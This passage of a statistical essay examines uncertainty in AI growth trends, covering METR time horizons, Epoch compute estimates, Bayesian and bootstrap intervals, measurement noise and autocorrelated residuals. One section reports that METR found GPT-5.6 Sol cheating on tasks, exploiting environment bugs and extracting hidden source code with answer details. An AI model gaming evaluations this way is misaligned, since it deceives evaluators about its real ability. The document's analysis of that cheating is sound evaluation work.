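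Two Bayesian models with the same definition therefore moved METR's figure in opposite directions. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks that no person had completed under timed conditions, for which METR estimates the human time. Moss included these tasks when measuring how far difficulty departs from human time, so errors in the estimates look like real variation in difficulty. Barry treated these tasks separately and defined his horizon for timed tasks only. METR puts the standard deviation of the errors at 1.05 in natural logarithms, and a factor of 4.7 is 1.55 on the same scale. If the errors are independent of the real variation, they would account for 46% of the unexplained variance on those tasks. Moss agreed that modelling the human times would probably narrow the gap between the two definitions.

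The 5-minute figure is therefore probably much too low. Kwa expected a better model to put the random-task horizon above METR's 42 minutes but below the typical-task horizon. Running longer chains would not settle the disagreement, because the result depends on how the model handles noisy human times.

The choice of definition has little effect on the estimated growth rate, because switching definitions multiplies every AI model's horizon by about the same factor. It does affect forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. At 4.3 months per doubling, a 22-fold gap in horizon shifts the date by 19 months. Under Moss's straight-line trend, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and in October 2030, 20 months later, for random ones.

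METR had not published a fully Bayesian version when it released the March note, but it wrote there that such a model was relatively unlikely to give results outside the existing confidence intervals. This is a modest claim because those intervals are wide.

### Coverage in simulations

Nobody can tell from real data which method has the right coverage, because the true value is unknown. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, therefore simulated small evaluations of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis of the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

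The standard formula and the percentile bootstrap both gave intervals that were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When an AI model answers all of 20 questions correctly, for example, the standard error is zero and every bootstrap resample also scores 100%, so both intervals shrink to a single point. A Bayesian interval with a flat prior runs from 84% to 99.9% for the same data.

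Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula designed for percentages, both had close to the stated coverage at every test length. When questions came in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every length. A standard error adjusted for the groups was still too small in short tests.

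However, the simulations favour the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that they used as the prior. When the two match, a correctly computed 95% credible interval must contain the true value 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size. The tests in which they did not match are more informative. In those tests, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as the standard formula's intervals, particularly in small samples.

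These results apply only partly to growth rates. A slope has no limits at 0 and 100%, and its errors are not simple successes and failures. For a trend with independent normal errors, Student's t-interval is the counterpart of the Wilson interval for percentages. The bootstrap's shortfall in small samples also applies to growth rates. The results for grouped questions apply to METR's task families too, at least for the horizon of a single AI model.

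The coverage of a Bayesian interval also depends on how close the prior is to the truth. For the five-model line with a known scatter and the prior centred on 207 days, with a standard deviation of 0.002, the 95% credible interval contains the true doubling time 98% of the time if that time is 207 days. Coverage falls to 86% if it is 118 days, and to 54% if it is 88.6 days, METR's post-2024 figure. Averaged over growth rates drawn from the prior, coverage is exactly 95%. Halving the standard error raises the 54% to 82%, in line with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, but a dozen models may not be enough to raise coverage much further.

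### Requirements and costs

Computing time is rarely a good reason to choose one method over another, since Bowyer and colleagues found it negligible compared with running the evaluations. Writing a Bayesian model, choosing its priors and checking it is a larger burden than the computing time. Long runs can still limit what an analyst tries, though. Moss did not fit a trend with a change of slope to the full dataset because the Stan runs took so long.

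| Method | What it needs | What the interval represents | How it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | A straight trend with independent, normal, equally spread errors | Scatter of AI models around the line | Too narrow if errors persist between releases | One formula |
| Bootstrap of AI models | Several dozen independent models | Variation in which models are on the list | Too narrow in short series | Hundreds or thousands of quick refits |
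| Bootstrap of tasks | Results for every task, grouped by family | Variation in tasks, with the AI models fixed | Omits release scatter; too wide for a trend if AI models get separate draws | Thousands of refits of every success curve |
| Joint Bayesian model | Results for every task, equations for all the data, and priors | Probable values of the trend, given the data, equations and priors | Misleading if the equations or priors are poor, even when the chains converge | Long MCMC runs, plus checks of the model and priors |

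## Errors in the individual data points

Each point on a growth chart is itself an estimate, whether of a time horizon or of the compute in a training run. On a logarithmic scale, the recorded value is the true value plus an error, and the least-squares slope splits in the same way:

fitted slope = slope of the true values + slope of the errors

The last term is the slope of a line fitted to the errors against release date. An error that is the same for every AI model therefore doesn't change the estimated growth rate, however large it is, but even a small error can change it a lot if it grows over time.

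### Constant, independent and drifting errors

If every data point is off by the same factor, the fitted line on a log scale moves up or down but its slope doesn't change. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. If every time is 50% too long, every horizon is also 50% too long, but the five-model doubling time is still 118 days.

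Independent errors have no trend on average, but in any one dataset they tilt the fitted line slightly, and the extra scatter widens the interval. In a short series, one error can change the slope substantially. Doubling Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in the five-model example raises the slope by (273 − 115)/45,470 = 0.0035 doublings a day, or 41%. Doubling the horizon of Claude Opus 4, near the middle of the series, lowers the slope by only 7%.

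A drifting error is worse because the interval doesn't reflect it. Suppose that compute estimates are right at first but gradually become too low, by a factor of 2 after five years. If the drift is steady on a log scale, it lowers the fitted growth rate by 0.2 doublings a year. A fitted growth of 5x a year (2.32 doublings) then means that the true growth is 2.52 doublings, or 5.7x. The drift changes the slope of the fitted line but not the residuals, so the interval is as narrow as it would be without the drift, even though it is around the wrong rate.

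If Epoch's 63 models had the same drift, true growth would be 4.8x a year, which is outside the 80% interval of 3.74x to 4.62x. Adding more models with the same drift would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Sources of error in a time horizon

Alexander Barry, in the March note for METR, estimated how far the main sources of error could move the horizons of recent AI models.

| Source of error | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
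|---|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | No separate figure |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Including public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 without them | Lower for most recent models without them |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |

METR's bootstrap intervals cover only the first row, which Barry considers the most important. Barry also found that the horizons generally stayed inside those intervals under reasonable changes to the analysis. But the slope can change noticeably even when horizons stay inside their intervals.

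Task selection matters so much because few tasks lie near any one horizon. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take one to four hours, the range in which the leading horizons of 2025 fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at one- to two-hour tasks but on none at two- to four-hour tasks. Only six tasks were in the longer range, and most were cybersecurity contests, so the failures may have had more to do with the tasks' subject than their length.

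The success curve is another source of error because it has only two parameters. As METR explained in January, the top and bottom of the curve can't move separately, so better results on very long tasks can lower an AI model's 80% horizon. Barry fitted Claude Opus 4.6's results with eleven alternatives, including curves with thicker tails and simple rolling averages. The reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Most other AI models' horizons were less sensitive to the choice of curve because they are further from the end of the task suite.

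The critics suspected that the logistic curve produced the exponential trend by itself. A METR employee replied in the comments that many other curves give the same trend. METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a log scale, and AI models' scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. The choice of curve therefore seems to affect the latest points more than the existence of the trend.

Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon also depends unusually heavily on public tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning research problems. Without the public tasks, the horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0–50% of the time and Opus 4.6 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry's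 simple checks found no sign of memorization. Barry suspects that the drop merely shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

### Noise in human task times

Barry estimated the noise in the human times from tasks that several people had completed and tasks with both an expert's estimate and a timed result. About 80% of individual timings are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of 4.

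Errors in METR's estimates of task length inflate the newest models' horizons most, which makes them drifting errors. A task is more likely to end up among the longest in the suite if METR overestimated its length, so most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. A model that completes them then gets too long a horizon. A weaker model's horizon depends mostly on shorter tasks, where overestimates and underestimates are closer to balancing.

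Barry first tried capping all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. The second approach was SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more noise to the data to estimate the effect of the noise already there:

1. Estimate the variance of the existing noise. In natural logarithms, Barry used 0.78²/n for a task that n people had completed and 1.05² for an expert's estimate.
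2. Multiply the recorded times by random factors whose variance is λ times the existing variance, and refit the success curve. Barry did this 200 times for each λ.
3. Fit the curve horizon(λ) = horizon(0) × e^(βλ) to the results.
4. Extend the curve to λ = −1, where the added noise would cancel the existing noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6, β is about 0.45. Adding as much noise as the data already contain raises the fitted horizon by a factor of 1.57, so removing the noise should divide it by 1.57, lowering it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

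The last step is a guess, since nobody can run a simulation with negative noise. The simulations also vary widely. When the added noise roughly equals the noise already in the data, 95% of the results for Opus 4.6 lie between no change and a 150% increase. Dividing the original horizon by 1 and by 2.5 gives a range of about 4.8 to 12 hours. So the 7-hour-38-minute figure indicates the likely direction and rough size of the error, but it is not a new measurement.

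After the adjustment, four success curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, compared with roughly 8 to 12 hours before. A flexible local fit did not always cross 50%, so SIMEX gave no result for it.

#### Effect on the doubling time

Adding Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026 (day 346), to the five-model example gives a doubling time of 107 days, with a 95% t-interval of 82 to 151 days. Replacing Opus 4.6's horizon with the SIMEX value lengthens the doubling time to 125 days, a shift of 1.4 standard errors. Barry found that the SIMEX correction had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

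The same SIMEX correction matters much less in a long series. The increase from GPT-2's 2 seconds to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 14.4 doublings, and the correction removes 0.65 of them, or 4.5%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found similar results when it carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. Such errors can be large and still change the slope little if they affect early and late models about equally.

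ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks. The second group would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks. AI progress from the short tasks to the long ones would then span 9.9 doublings in task length instead of the recorded 8.9, so the reported growth rate would be 10% too low.

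### When equal multiples are not equal progress

Even perfectly measured human times could mislead if they were a poor guide to how hard tasks are for AI. The flexible difficulty curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's results tests this. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several polynomial pieces, and it cannot fall as human time increases. All 26 AI models share this curve, whereas Barry had tried a separate spline for each model.

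Because the curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 3-minute one. Elsewhere the curve is close to straight. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by 0.1 units per doubling of human time in the flat region and by 1 unit elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one then requires a gain in ability of 0.33 units, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires 3.3 units, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. If ability rose at a steady rate, the first increase would take a tenth as long as the second.

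The flat region also magnifies errors. In the same illustration, an error of 0.1 units in an AI model's ability would double or halve its horizon. The 2023 versions of GPT-4, with horizons of about 3.5 minutes, are in this region and at the start of any trend that begins in 2023. If both GPT-4 horizons are really twice as long as estimated, the doubling time of the earlier seven-model line rises from 138 to 168 days, and if they are half as long, it falls to 117 days.

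Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have risen exponentially. Their curve mainly improves the fit for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models it nearly coincides with the straight line. For now, this problem should therefore have little effect on recent growth estimates.

However, difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond the current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Another flat stretch in difficulty among such tasks would look like a sudden acceleration in progress, and a steep stretch would look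 like a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, which would make flat and steep stretches visible.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Repeated runs were unanimous 83% of the time, against about 60% predicted. This gap also reflects differences between tasks of equal length. METR's curve gives an AI model the same chance of success on every two-hour task, but the model can reliably do some of them and reliably fails others. The extra agreement doesn't mean that one run influences the next.

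METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, a range close to its 50% horizon at the time, and always failed on another third. If it had a 50% chance on each task, six independent runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that the model has a 50% chance on every task of that length.

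Running one task more times gives very little information about other tasks of the same length. METR's bootstrap largely accounts for this because it resamples tasks as well as runs.

### Three horizons for one AI model

Some errors come from an unsettled definition. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

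| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Discarding attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Even before any attempts are discarded, only five of the suite's 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement.

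The first interval describes how the 11.3-hour estimate would vary with different tasks under the same rule. It cannot include the effect of changing the rule, and both other estimates lie well above the interval. More tasks would narrow each interval, but the three estimates would still differ. A Bayesian could give each rule a probability, but that would treat a choice about what to measure as an unknown fact.

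The estimated growth rate depends strongly on how cheating is scored. If GPT-5.6 Sol is added to the six-model series at the date of METR's post (day 487), the doubling time is 134 days when cheating counts as failure, 86 days when METR discards the attempts, and at most 69 days when cheating counts as success. Applying one rule to every AI model makes the points comparable but can still bias the growth rate. If newer models cheat more often on tasks they could have solved honestly, METR's standard rule would understate their ability by a growing amount.

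METR does not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of other leading models, partly because of its scores on other benchmarks and partly because of the long-term trend. Relying on the trend is reasonable when judging a single model, but a researcher estimating the trend can't use it to choose between the three values.

### The accuracy of compute estimates

Training compute has a clearer definition, but counting it can involve judgement even for a well-documented model. For the original transformer of 2017, Epoch AI adds up the operations in each layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut based on the number of parameters gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if it includes all 213 million. Most of the gap comes from the parameters that store the vocabulary, which need almost no arithmetic.

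Undisclosed training runs are much harder to estimate. Epoch AI grades its confidence in each entry and now defines each grade as a 90% interval, according to its *Changelog*.

| Grade | 90% interval | Standard deviation (doublings) | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | 1.0 | Developer reports the figure, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 2.0 | MedBERT, where the number format is unknown and could change compute fourfold |
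| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.0 | GPT-4, where Epoch relies on second-hand reports of hardware and training time |

The standard deviations assume that errors are normally distributed on a log scale. Each model's grade applies to the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade indicates.

Independent errors are a minor concern with as many models as Epoch's 63. If those models were spread evenly over seven years, the reported interval would imply a scatter of about 1.9 doublings around the trend. If they all had the Confident grade, independent errors would account for about a quarter of the variance of that scatter, and removing them would narrow the interval by only 14%. Even a 31-fold overestimate of the last model's compute would raise the growth rate only from about 4.17x to 4.37x a year.

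Errors that drift over time are a bigger risk. When a developer doesn't disclose utilization, Epoch AI has to assume a value. Among 22 models with utilization figures, Epoch found that utilization grew 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. If Epoch had estimated compute for all 63 models by assuming the same utilization at every date, true compute growth would be 4.6x a year instead of the estimated 4.17x. The actual bias should be much smaller, because Epoch counts operations where it can and otherwise takes utilization from similar models of the same period.

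Estimates from benchmark scores could drift in the opposite direction. Better algorithms let newer AI models reach a given score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute of newer ones. To limit this, Epoch AI compares models with others of similar efficiency. It compared leading language models from 2024 with models that were roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient.

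### Including the errors in an interval

A Bayesian model can treat the true value of each data point as another unknown:

recorded value = true value + error

true value = a + b·date + model deviation

The researcher gives the errors a distribution, such as a normal distribution whose standard deviation depends on the Epoch grade. Uncertain points then count for less, as in the joint models described earlier. If the true values scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, a Speculative estimate gets 28% of the weight of a Confident one.

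A drift needs its own parameter, which the compute figures can't determine because any growth in the recorded values could be true growth, drift or a mixture. Information about the drift has to come from elsewhere. In the worst case described above, the prior could come from Epoch's 22 utilization figures. Utilization growth of 1.1x a year is 0.14 doublings, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Using this prior changes the growth estimate to 4.6x a year, with an 80% interval of 4.0x to 5.2x instead of 3.74x to 4.62x. Adding more AI models to the list would reduce the uncertainty from scatter but not from drift.

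A bootstrap can simulate the same drift. In each draw, the researcher resamples the AI models, picks one rate of utilization growth at random, corrects every compute figure for it and refits the line. Every AI model in a draw needs the same rate, because differences between separate rates would mostly average out and barely widen the interval.

Independent errors are easy to count twice in a bootstrap. The recorded values already contain one set of errors, and resampling the models reproduces their effect. Multiplying each value by another random factor would make the interval for Epoch's 63 models about 12% too wide if they were all rated Confident. Adding random errors doesn't cause this double-counting when the bootstrap keeps the list of AI models fixed, as METR's does.

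Noise in human task times is harder to handle because it shifts the horizons as well as making them less precise. A Bayesian model can pull doubtful times towards more typical ones. Suppose that true task lengths centre on 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2 in natural logarithms. If METR records a task as 16 hours from an expert's estimate, its most probable true length is 7.6 hours. If the 16 hours is instead the average time of four people who completed the task, the most probable length is 14.1 hours. A full model would also use the AI results, since a task recorded as 16 hours is probably shorter if weak AI models often complete it.

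A bootstrap that draws new times around the recorded ones adds noise to times that are already noisy. In Barry's simulations, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by more than half on average. The resulting interval would be wider, as it should be, but its centre would move further from the probable true value.

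## Autocorrelated residuals

If one AI model lies above the trend line, the next one often does too. This correlation between residuals that are close in time is called autocorrelation. The t-interval, the bootstrap that resamples individual AI models, and the simpler Bayesian models all assume there is none.

The simplest form is first-order autocorrelation, in which each error carries over part of the one before:

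e_t = ρ·e_(t−1) + w_t

Here e_t is the error of the t-th AI model in order of release, w_t is a new independent shock, and ρ is the correlation between successive errors. If ρ is 0.45, a model that is one doubling above the line raises the expected error of the next model by 0.45 doublings, of the one after by 0.20, and of the third by 0.09. (At ρ = 1 the shocks would never fade, which requires a different model of the trend.)

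### Where the correlation comes from

Developers build on their own earlier models and on their competitors' methods, so an unusually good training recipe can raise the scores of several releases in a row. In the benchmark data of Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and a line fitted to earlier models slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

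Such runs are possible because the deviations come mostly from the AI models themselves rather than from noise in single tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) removed the release-date trend from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. The remaining deviations had an average correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks. Averaging the five scores would therefore reduce their variance by only 23%, compared with 80% if the deviations were independent.

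Shared tasks are another source of autocorrelation. Models released close together have similar horizons, so their estimates depend on the same few tasks of about that length. If METR has overestimated the length of those tasks, it overestimates the horizons of all these models, but not of models released two years earlier.

Including only record-setting models also makes the residuals correlated. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the trend lines include only models whose horizon exceeds every earlier one. In the five-model example, o3 is 0.352 doublings above the line, and the line takes 42 days to rise that far. Any model that broke o3's record within those 42 days would also be above the line.

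Correlated errors can make some comparisons more precise. METR wrote in its January note that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" because the models' performance is correlated. Suppose two log horizons each have a standard error of 0.5 doublings. Their difference has a standard error of 0.71 doublings if the errors are independent, but 0.45 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, because much of the error cancels.

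Errors that all models share equally, such as those from METR's shared tasks, barely affect the slope. Autocorrelation makes the slope less certain because only models released close together share their errors. The slope depends mainly on the early and late models, which don't share errors with each other.

### How much wider the interval should be

The formula for the effective sample size of a Markov chain also works for errors around a trend. Errors one step apart have a correlation of ρ, errors two steps apart ρ² and so on, so in a long series the variance of their average grows by a factor of

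1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The same factor applies to the slope of a long, evenly spaced series.

| ρ | Variance factor | Standard error factor | Independent points that 20 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 13 |
| 0.45 | 2.64 | 1.62 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.45, the true standard error is 1.62 times the usual one by the large-sample formula. With 20 evenly spaced points, the slope's true standard error is slightly lower, at 1.48 times what it would be if the errors were independent with the same variance. But the residuals also understate the scatter, because the fitted line follows the slow swings in the errors. Together, the two effects make the usual standard error too small by a factor of 1.61, so the large-sample formula happens to work well here. A nominal 95% t-interval would contain the true slope only about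 80% of the time.

Published intervals can be very narrow without this correction. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a regression on 47 frontier models to estimate that training compute doubles every 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1–5.5 months. If ρ were 0.45, the correction would widen the interval to 5.0–5.6 months, because the 47 models would carry only about as much information as 18 independent ones. This change is small because the series covers 14 years of very fast growth. The correction would matter more in a test of whether growth had recently changed.

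More models from the same period add little information. If a researcher doubled the list from 20 to 40 models by filling the gaps, the correlation between neighbouring residuals would rise from 0.45 to √0.45 = 0.67. The 40 models would then be equivalent to 7.9 independent ones, compared with 7.6 for the original 20.

### Resampling models in blocks

The variance of a least-squares slope is the sum, over all pairs of models s and t, of

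d_s × d_t × covariance(e_s, e_t) / S²

where d is a model's distance from the average date and S is the sum of the squared distances. Pairing each model with itself gives the usual variance. Autocorrelation adds the pairs of neighbours.

A bootstrap that resamples single rows ignores the correlation between neighbouring residuals, so the slopes it produces vary too little. Suppose that three successive models from one laboratory all lie above the trend line because they share a good training recipe. Without that recipe, all three would have been lower. Row resampling draws each model independently, so it may drop one, repeat another and keep the third, but it does not shift all three together.

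The moving-block bootstrap, which Künsch introduced in 1989, works like residual resampling but draws blocks of neighbouring residuals instead of single ones. A series of 20 residuals has 18 overlapping blocks of three. For each resample, the researcher draws seven of these blocks at random with replacement, joins them and drops the last residual to get 20.

Resampling in blocks preserves the correlation within each block but not where two blocks meet. Short blocks therefore miss much of the correlation, while long blocks leave few blocks to draw from. The table uses the large-sample formula to show how much of the 2.64 variance factor each block length reproduces at ρ = 0.45.

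| Block length | Blocks per resample of 20 | Variance factor reproduced | Standard error too small by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.45 | 26% |
| 3 | 7 | 1.74 | 19% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.05 | 12% |
| 10 | 2 | 2.34 | 6% |

These figures are optimistic because the calculation treats the residuals as the true errors. Blocks of ten also give only 11 blocks to choose from and 121 possible resamples, so the percentiles depend heavily on a few chance features of the data.

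Common rules for block length give short blocks. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for ozone measurements, sets the length to the fourth root of the number of observations, which is about 2 for 20 points. In its example from Mace Head in Ireland, where ρ is 0.34, the block bootstrap widened the intervals of every trend method that had ignored autocorrelation. *Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (2008) uses the cube root, which is about 3 for 20 points, but its simulated series had 500 and 1,000 points.

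The stationary bootstrap of Politis and Romano (1994) uses blocks of random length. After each residual, it jumps to a random place in the series with a fixed probability, and otherwise continues with the next residual. If the jump probability is one third, blocks average three residuals and the method reproduces a variance factor of 1.86, so the standard error is still 16% too small. In the physics simulations in *Stationary Bootstrap* (2021), the method's 68% intervals had very close to 68% coverage, but only in long series.

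Other tests also suggest that 20 points are too few. In *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026), the block bootstrap reached its stated coverage only at larger effective sample sizes.

We can instead fit an autoregressive model to the residuals, resample the shocks w_t, and rebuild the errors from them. Unlike the block bootstrap, this doesn't break the correlation where blocks meet. In one test model in *Model-free Bootstrap for a General Class of Stationary Time Series* (2019), this method's coverage was close to 95% with 100 points, clearly better than the block bootstrap's. But it needs a good estimate of ρ, which a series of 20 points rarely provides.

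### Resampling clusters

If residuals are correlated within groups rather than over time, a researcher can resample whole groups. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared AI models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals, in 200 groups of six pairs that shared the same background literature. Resampling groups instead of pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, but the models' ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

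Correlation within groups multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation within a group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies this factor to groups of test questions. With six pairs per group, a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.12 would widen an interval by 11% to 27%.

Laboratories are the obvious groups to resample for a growth trend, but there are usually few of them. A list of 20 frontier models might come from only four laboratories, which gives 35 distinct resamples if order is ignored. The percentile interval would then be far too narrow, for the same reason as with five models. Grouping by laboratory also misses the correlation caused by methods that spread between laboratories. Cluster resampling therefore works much better for METR's 80 or so task families than for the few developers whose models it tests.

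### Estimating ρ from a short series

Estimates of ρ from the residuals are too low, because the fitted line passes close to the points and the residuals therefore change sign more often than the true errors do. An interval widened using such an estimate is still too narrow.

In the five-model example, the residuals alternate in sign: −0.227, +0.352, −0.214, +0.216 and −0.128. The products of successive residuals add up to −0.229. Dividing by the sum of squared residuals, 0.2845, gives an estimated ρ of −0.81. Even if the true errors were independent, estimates for these five dates would average −0.38 and vary widely, so −0.81 is weak grounds for the much narrower interval it would imply if taken literally.

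The bias is smaller with 20 evenly spaced points but still matters. If the true ρ is zero, the estimate averages −0.10. If the true ρ is 0.45, it averages about 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.2. Using 0.25 instead of 0.45 would widen the interval by a factor of 1.29 rather than 1.62.

Tests for autocorrelation have the same problem. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) simulated series whose level and slope could change halfway, a common design in health research. With 24 points and a true ρ of 0.8, the widely used Durbin–Watson test detected positive autocorrelation only 26% of the time. With fewer than 12 points, it never did. Finding no significant autocorrelation in the residuals from a dozen AI models is therefore almost no evidence that it is absent.

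Residuals can also look autocorrelated because the fitted trend has the wrong shape. *TasteVal* (2026) fits a straight line on a log scale to a measure of AI systems' research judgement. The residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, so neighbours tend to have the same sign. Widening the interval around that line would not correct its shape, so researchers should plot the residuals before choosing a remedy.

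### Robust standard errors

Newey and West's 1987 method keeps the least-squares line and changes only its standard error. It estimates the covariances between residuals one step apart, two steps apart and so on, up to a chosen lag, and adds them to the variance with decreasing weights. For 20 points, a common rule sets the lag at 2, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Blocks of three give the same weights, so the standard error would be 19% too small at ρ = 0.45 even if the covariances were known perfectly. In practice, the bias in the residuals makes it even smaller.

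Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, tested this method on series with 20 different patterns of autocorrelation. For series of 20 and 50 points, they found the following average coverage for nominal 95% intervals:

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Prais–Winsten | 88.0% |
| Ordinary least squares | 84.3% |
| Automatically chosen error model | 80.8% |
| Newey–West | 74.3% |
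| Correct error model, with three parameters | 65.2% |

The robust standard errors and the correct error model both did worse than ignoring autocorrelation. The correct model did worse because it had more parameters to estimate from the same few points. Prais–Winsten estimates only one autocorrelation parameter, ρ. It subtracts ρ times the previous observation from each observation and fits the line to the result, with a special adjustment for the first point.

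Turner and colleagues were less negative about Newey–West, which usually had better coverage than least squares unless the autocorrelation was small. They used a fixed lag of one and wider intervals based on the t-distribution, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, coverage was usually below 90%. Both studies tested estimates of an interruption's effect rather than a single trend line, so their percentages are only a rough guide to growth rates.

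*Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) found a similar weakness in a different problem, estimating how reliable prediction intervals are. Both the moving-block bootstrap and a Newey–West-type standard error substantially understated the uncertainty when errors persisted for a long time.

The best alternative in Turner and colleagues' simulations was restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which accounts for the fitted line when estimating ρ. But with fewer than 12 points, REML failed to produce a result about 30% of the time, and plain least squares had the best coverage. Bottomley and colleagues give similar advice for very short series. So the t-interval is a reasonable starting point for METR's 11 record-setters, though it is more likely to be too narrow than too wide.

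### An autoregressive term with a prior

A Bayesian model can treat ρ as another unknown and average over its plausible values instead of choosing one. With flat priors on the intercept and slope, the likelihood for ρ is the same one that REML uses, so the model also accounts for the line having been estimated from the data.

Averaging over the posterior for ρ widens the interval slightly. For example, if the posterior gives ρ a 50% probability of being 0.45 and 25% each of being 0.25 and 0.65, the average variance factor is 2.91, compared with 2.64 at ρ = 0.45. The average is higher because the factor rises more when ρ increases by 0.2 than it falls when ρ decreases by the same amount.

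With 20 points, the prior on ρ matters a lot. A prior that is flat from −1 to 1 allows alternating residuals in a short series to narrow the interval. A prior restricted to positive values prevents this, and the sources of correlation described above support it. Published series could suggest a typical value. Turner and colleagues found a median of 0.2 in 180 health series, with the middle half between 0 and 0.6, but those estimates are probably also biased downward, and autocorrelation in AI data may differ from that in health data.

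#### Uneven release dates

AI models do not come out at regular intervals, so "the previous model" may be a week old or four months old. The correlation should decay with elapsed time. If ρ is the correlation between models released 60 days apart, then for a gap of g days

correlation = ρ^(g/60)

Each model's expected error is this correlation times the previous model's error. With ρ = 0.45, the correlations across the four gaps in the five-model example (51, 36, 77 and 109 days) are 0.51, 0.62, 0.36 and 0.23. The errors of two models released on the same day would have a correlation of 1, which is too high for models from competing laboratories, so a fuller statistical model would add an independent error for each release.

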